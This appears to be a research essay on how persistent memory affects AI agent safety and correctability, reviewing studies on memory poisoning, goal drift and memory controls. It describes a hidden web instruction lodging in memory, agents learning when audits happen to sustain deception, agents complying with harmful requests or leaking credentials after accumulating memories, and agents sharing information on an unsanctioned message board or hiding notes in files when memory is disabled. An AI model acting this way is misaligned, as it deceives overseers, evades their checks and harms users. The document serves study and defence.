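A summary is lost if any message it is based on is deleted. With 1% of messages deleted, a summary based on four messages has about a 4% chance of being lost (1 − 0.99⁴), and one based on 130 messages has about a 73% chance. The measured losses were 3.8% for summaries of four-message stretches and 73.0% for summaries of whole sessions. The system can rewrite lost summaries from the remaining messages, but this takes more model calls.

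In the office move, a summary of a whole session might contain both the employee's condition and the head of operations' rule about drafts. Deleting the condition would then make the rule unreadable too, unless the harness had pinned the rule separately.

Linera leaves the links between records readable, so an auditor could still see that a message existed and which records came from it, but couldn't read the message. A company can often keep enough for an audit by recording the decision without the private reason, for example "HR approved a ground-floor desk on 14 April". The GDPR also allows a company to keep data it needs for a legal obligation or claim. If neither option applies, the company can no longer fully explain the decision. Encryption can't remove information that the employee repeated elsewhere, that someone copied out earlier, or that a model learned in training.

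### Do these controls cost too much?

Every check takes time, and some need a person. Lam and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between speed and safety. Ding and colleagues argue that controls are necessary only when a record both lasts and has consequences. This is their reply to a stronger objection, that developers may be right to neglect rollback because most of what an agent stores is disposable. If the agent records the wrong number of coat hooks, for example, someone can correct it. Their reply seems right, and it makes the time and human effort that checks require much easier to accept.

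MemTX took about as long as the alternatives and used at most 14% more tokens. Its strictest setting blocks outside actions unless memory contains at least one record that has passed every check. When Li and colleagues applied this setting to all tasks, starting with no such records, success on a harder set of tests fell by up to 30 percentage points. When they applied it only to tasks meant to have effects outside the system, the number of successes in the 90 main cases fell by at most four. This narrower use also blocked a few more traps in the harder set, though the weakest model did worse there. Once memory contained vetted records, neither approach made a significant difference to the results.

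Human attention is likely to be the scarcer resource, as GovMem's many referrals suggest. If an agent changes 200 records a day but only 2% of the changes affect spending, permissions or promises to other people, a person who reviews only those has four to check each day.

The company still has to decide which records belong in that 2%. The agent shouldn't make this choice, because it could avoid a check by calling a record unimportant. In MemTX, the harness sets the level of risk, and the agent has no tool to change it. But a record can become important later. A rough note in March that the lift is two metres deep does no harm until May, when the agent uses it to order a £4,000 table. The harness therefore has to check the records behind an expensive or irreversible action just before the agent takes it, even if they needed no approval when written.

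## Can better memory make an AI system harder to correct?

Better memory can make an AI system harder to correct, because a mistake that would have disappeared at the next reset stays in the records and affects later work. But the same records help people find the mistake. Researchers disagree about which effect matters more, so they also disagree about whether agents should regularly start afresh or remember as much as they can.

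### Resets as a safeguard

An agent that forgets everything between tasks is easier to check because, as Ding and colleagues explain, its developer can consider one task at a time. If the prompt is clean and the tool calls are authorised, nothing from earlier tasks can cause problems.

Suppose supplier A's website contains a hidden instruction for AI agents to recommend supplier A. An agent that resets after every task may obey it once, but an agent with a memory may save "supplier A is the recommended firm" and rely on it for weeks. *DriftGuard* (2026) uses the term "memory drift" for cases like this, where a wrong instruction enters memory and memory searches keep bringing it back into harmless tasks. A filter on new prompts won't catch the instruction because it is already in memory.

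*Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks* (DeChant, 2025) describes further dangers from an agent's memory of its own past. To sustain a complicated deception, an agent has to remember what it has done and what it has told people. An agent that remembers earlier safety audits could also learn when they happen and what they cover. DeChant cites an experiment in which GPT-4 deceived people about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. This is weak evidence about long-term memory because the scratchpad held only the model's reasoning about the current task.

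### What a reset removes

A reset deletes good instructions along with bad ones. Summaries lose many standing instructions, and a full reset loses all of them unless the harness reloads them. A reset can also undo corrections. If the head of operations tells the agent in April to stop giving suppliers the moving date, and a reset then deletes her message, the agent will repeat the mistake in May.

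An agent without memory also can't explain why it chose supplier A. DeChant, who argues for both sides, points out that people need an accurate history of an agent's actions to explain them. *RADE* (2026) similarly argues that a system that updates often but doesn't remember what it used to do is changing without learning.

An agent could reset often and still follow its rules if the harness reloaded a short list of commitments at the start of each session. The company could keep a complete log that the agent never reads, so people could still investigate what it had done. It is harder to decide whether the agent should also keep what it has learned on its own, such as lessons, habits and conclusions about what people want.

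### How learning can change a goal

Seth Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that this kind of learning can change how an AI system applies its goals. Herd is writing about future language-model systems with roughly human abilities, but the argument doesn't depend on that level of ability:

1. Companies will want agents that learn on the job. A person who couldn't form new memories could follow written instructions, but would never learn a job's common errors and exceptions.
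2. An agent that learns will store new beliefs, and some beliefs change how it acts on its goals. Herd compares this to a child who becomes vegetarian after finding out where meat comes from.
3. A new belief can change what a goal covers. An agent whose training taught it to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people might conclude that some animals or AI systems count as people. It would have the same values but apply them very differently.
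4. Developers can't easily block only this kind of learning, because an agent that can remember where to file a report can also remember a conclusion about its goals.

Herd's follow-up, *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025), describes how an agent might reach such a conclusion. An agent on a long task often has to ask why it is doing something. For example, it may be sorting product reviews to judge a product, and judging the product because a user asked. It might then ask why it does what users ask. To answer, it might consider how its values would apply in situations far from its training, such as being in charge, where nobody has tested its behavior. Memory preserves the answer after the session ends, so later sessions can act on it and build on it.

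Herd thinks the agent could reach a harmless conclusion, such as that its goal is to follow instructions or to be helpful in the way its developers intended. But it could also decide that being harmless means forcing people to be safe. Herd considers the outcome very hard to predict and, as of September 2025, had found no experiment that tested it directly.

*The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, takes up Herd's concern. It warns that an agent could behave well when first deployed but become consistently misaligned, pursuing aims its developers don't want, through updates to its memory. One reply in the discussion of that post is that training puts much stronger pressure on a model than the selection of text memories does, so if training didn't produce a desire for power, ordinary use probably won't either.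 A possible exception is when developers fought such tendencies hard in training but do nothing about them afterwards.

This is a good reason to doubt that dangerous aims will spread through memory by selection alone. It is a weaker answer to Herd, whose argument requires only that a system reach one conclusion and store it. The conclusion could be quite ordinary. In the office move, the agent might decide that the head of operations really wants a quick move, save this as a lesson, and start treating her rule about drafts as a formality.

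### Five layers that can change

*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) treats a persistent agent as a policy that changes over time, where a policy is whatever determines what the agent does in each situation. Each step can change the agent's internal state, only part of which people can observe. Tallam worries that an agent may change faster than the observable part shows.

Tallam divides the state into five layers and gives each a score from 0 to 1 for how often it changes (μ), how strongly it affects the other layers and later behaviour (c), how easily people can reverse a change (r) and how easily they can observe it (o). The "governance load", or difficulty of controlling the layer, is

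g = μ*c*(1 − *r*) / (*o* + 0.05)

| Layer | Changes (μ) | Influence (c) | Reversible (r) | Observable (o) | Load (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Later training in values and behaviour | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Self-description, a text about what kind of assistant the agent is | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Memory | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
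| Changes to the weights during use | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

Tallam chose these scores to illustrate the idea and didn't measure them, so they don't show that memory is 30 times as hard to control as a self-description. The reasoning behind the scores is more useful. Anyone can compare two versions of a self-description and restore the old one. A reviewer can also read a memory, but can't tell from it how strongly it will affect the agent's next decision.

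The layers also affect one another. If someone edits the self-description, the agent may store different memories as a result, and these stay when the old description returns. Tallam tested this with GPT-4.1 mini. The original description asked for careful answers that acknowledged uncertainty, and the edited one asked for short, decisive answers. Under the edited description, the agent built up memories from users who wanted speed. Tallam then restored the original description but left the memories in place. Another model scored the answers to five difficult work questions from 1 to 7:

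| Condition | Decisive style | Match with current description |
|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memory | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memory | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, with memory | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memory kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

Restoring the text that people can see most easily left about two-thirds of the behaviour change in place, since (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

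Tallam calls the experiment preliminary, and its result has another possible explanation. One of the users' messages asked the agent to remember that speed mattered more to this team than completeness, so an agent that still answered quickly after the change may have been following that request. To distinguish the two explanations, Tallam would have needed an agent that received the same messages under the original description throughout.

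### Experiments on memory and safety

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents become less safe as they learn from experience. In one experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through software problems for three rounds and saved the strategies it learned. The researchers then gave it harmful coding requests, with and without those strategies.

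In another test, the researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each contained a history of earlier actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. In one medical case, the model recommended deep breathing to a user who had been shot, because reassurance had received good feedback before. The researchers also tried telling the models to treat memories as references and decide for themselves.

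| Measure | No memory | With memory | With memory and the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Harmful coding requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Unsafe responses in the 40 cases, average over models | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |

The researchers wrote the histories themselves, so the 71.8% measures how readily models follow a bad precedent, not how often ordinary work creates one. The coding result is more worrying because the agent made those memories itself. But the baseline had no memory at all, so some of the effect may come from having a lot of text about coding in the context.

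Shao and colleagues also simulated 100 rounds of customer service. The agent's safety was steady until about round 60, then collapsed. Shortly before, the agent had received a high rating after refunding an unreasonable request, and it began to associate refunds with high ratings. The simulation was small, with ten test requests at each check, but it suggests that a monthly average could miss the moment when an agent learns something harmful.

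Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, asked whether harmless memories could make an agent less safe simply by building up. They ran an email assistant on an Enron employee's old mailbox, and mistakes accumulated both with and without memory because the emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse. Counting mistakes over time therefore wouldn't show whether memory caused them.

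The researchers gave the agent the same 40 requests each time and changed only the amount of memory, loading the first 200 interactions, then the first 400, and so on. They counted a violation only if the answer was unsafe with memory and safe without it, and if they could trace the unsafe content to a stored item. In simulations of a medical practice and a university office, memory systems that searched widely through old material reached violation rates of about 30% to 50%. A system that kept only recent material mostly stayed between 10% and 20%, however long the history was.

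Many of these requests had already caused a violation in a pilot run, so the percentages are far higher than an office should expect. A random set of requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates. Shuffling the interactions did not remove the trend for most systems, which suggests that the amount of stored material matters more than its order.

An assistant handling the office move could easily make some of these mistakes. In one, an assistant used an old postcode from memory although the current email corrected it. In another, a summary combined two employees' severance payments into a range of 15,000 to 25,000, and the assistant promised a third employee 20,000.

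The researchers also tested OpenClaw and a similar program called SecLaw on 20 programming tasks, after adding up to 20,000 tokens of harmless, unrelated notes to the agent's memory. Agents exposed passwords or other credentials more often as the notes grew, in all seven combinations of model and program. With GPT-5.4, the exposure rate reached 10% in OpenClaw and 30% in SecLaw, or two and six of only 20 tasks.

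These results are good evidence that memory creates new ways for agents to go wrong. They can't show whether memory makes agents less safe overall, because the main measure counts only harm. If a stored warning prevented a mistake, that didn't count in memory's favour. Also, an agent with no stored information about other patients can't reveal any. In a preliminary comparison, agents committed more violations in total with memory than without it, which partly answers this objection.

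A program that used only the request and the retrieved memories detected 97% to 98% of the violations before the model wrote its answer. Its other scores imply that about half of its alarms were false. That rate would be acceptable if an alarm only made the agent answer again without memory, but not if a person had to review each alarm.

### Memory that nobody designed

A reset protects people only if it removes everything the agent can read again later. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with agents it intended to keep apart. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of the agents had shared information through an unsanctioned message board. Agents that started later could read what earlier ones had left, so the board worked as a shared memory that nobody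 had designed.

Redwood Research, whose staff took part in the investigation, reports that OpenAI said agents had used such boards in training since May. *How good are slop-vestigators* mentions another board, which researchers found on a little-known German wiki.

Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) studied something similar under controlled conditions in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*. They instructed one agent to pursue a harmful aim, then tested whether later agents without that instruction would carry it out after reading the first agent's notes. Some did, even after many unrelated sessions. Having another model review the notes roughly halved the problem. Removing the memory tool reduced it much further but didn't end it, because agents left notes in ordinary files instead.

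None of this happened when the first agent had its normal instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that current agents develop such aims by themselves. But it does show that an agent can still store information elsewhere when a feature called "memory" is switched off. In the office move, it could use comments in the floor-plan spreadsheet, calendar entries or draft emails. A company that relies on resets has to clear or check these too.

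Memory also helped stop the problem in one experiment. A later agent recognised the harmful note and added a warning, and the agents after it didn't act on the note. A complete reset would have removed both the note and the warning.

### When a good record preserves a bad decision

An accurate record can preserve a mistake. Suppose the agent ruled out supplier C on 10 March because it thought the quote didn't include insurance. It had missed the second page, where the insurance was listed. The record correctly states what the agent decided, when and why. Every later session reads it, so supplier C is missing from the comparison of quotes, the forecast and the recommendation to the head of operations. By May, three documents that seem to support the decision all rely on the same misreading.

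Careful record-keeping can make this worse. A date, a source and an unbroken history make an entry look reliable, but they establish only where it came from. The refund in the simulation by Shao and colleagues was similar, because the customer really had given a high rating. Lam and colleagues describe how an agent might learn a convoluted way to do a simple task and keep using it, which prevents it from finding a better one. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes memories as "silently authoritative" when they come from a passing interaction but an agent later treats them as established knowledge.

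If the agent had forgotten its decision, it would have read supplier C's quote again and might have noticed the second page. This is one of the best arguments for resets, because they give the agent another chance to catch old mistakes. But the agent could also make new mistakes when it redoes the work, and rereading every quote in every session would take a lot of compute.

A better record could keep most of this benefit. The agent could write "No insurance found on page 1 of supplier C's quote. Reconsider if the quote includes it elsewhere" and link to the quote. A later session could then check the reason instead of relying on the conclusion. Before an expensive order, the company could also give a new session the original quotes without the earlier decision, then compare the two decisions.

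The agent should handle a person's bad decision differently, because it has no authority to change that decision. If the finance director's £45,000 cap is too low for any supplier to do the move, the agent should tell the director.

### Four ways to limit memory

A company can limit how long mistakes last without deleting everything. Each method has a cost:

| Method | How it works | What the company gives up |
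|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | Someone checks the memory at set times | Staff time, and protection from mistakes between reviews |
| Expiry by default | An entry lapses unless someone renews it | Useful facts and rules that nobody renews |
| Partial reset | The harness clears some kinds of memory and keeps others | Useful lessons, and any certainty that the problem has gone |
| Human-readable memory | The agent stores only text that people can read | Other forms of memory that may work better |

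Tallam recommends basing the frequency of reviews on the deepest layer that is changing. If the agent updates its memory every day, a monthly look at its self-description isn't enough. Reading a memory doesn't show how it affects behaviour, so the company should also test behaviour, for example by giving the agent the same difficult requests each week and comparing its answers. DeChant's point about audits also applies, so the company should keep the tests out of the agent's memory. DeChant notes that an agent's own history is easier to withhold from it than most information, because the agent can't find it on the internet.

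*VerificAgent* (2025) describes a stricter version in which people check the memory and then freeze it, so an auditor has a single readable document to certify. This would suit instructions for filling in a purchasing form, but it would suit the spending cap less well, because the frozen memory would still contain £45,000 after the finance director had raised the cap.

**Expiry by default.** *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (2025) found that few agents let old memories fade or put time limits on them. Al-Tawaha and colleagues measured a low, flat violation rate for recent-only memory, which is a good argument for time limits. But commitments shouldn't expire, so the limit should apply only to the agent's own lessons and conclusions. If these lapsed after 30 days, the mistake about supplier C would end on 9 April. This works only if the agent has to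 go back to the source to renew an entry. If it can copy its old conclusion into a new note, the mistake lasts another 30 days.

In a partial reset, the harness could clear the agent's lessons every few weeks but keep its commitments, its unfinished tasks and the original messages. The agent would lose some useful knowledge, such as which supplier answers the phone. The company also has to know where the problem is. In Tallam's experiment, restoring the self-description left in place the memories that carried the change. To find the problem, the company could run the same task with and without the agent's lessons, much as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did. If the answers differ, someone can look for the memory responsible. Because the task has to run twice, this check is best kept for important decisions.

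**Human-readable memory.** *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* argues that people are less likely to lose control of agents that store their goals in readable text. DeChant proposes that people be able to read an agent's memories, add or delete them, and separate them from the rest of the system, while the agent itself should not be able to edit them. Training an agent's experience into its weights would not meet most of these requirements. The rule against editing conflicts with the many current designs in which agents revise their own notes. A log that the agent can add to but not alter would come close to satisfying that rule.

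A readable memory can still be hard to judge. The model that reviewed notes for Das and colleagues was worse at catching those that looked like ordinary policies or lessons. For example, a reviewer could easily understand the note "Supplier C's quote doesn't include insurance" but would have no reason to doubt it without opening the quote.
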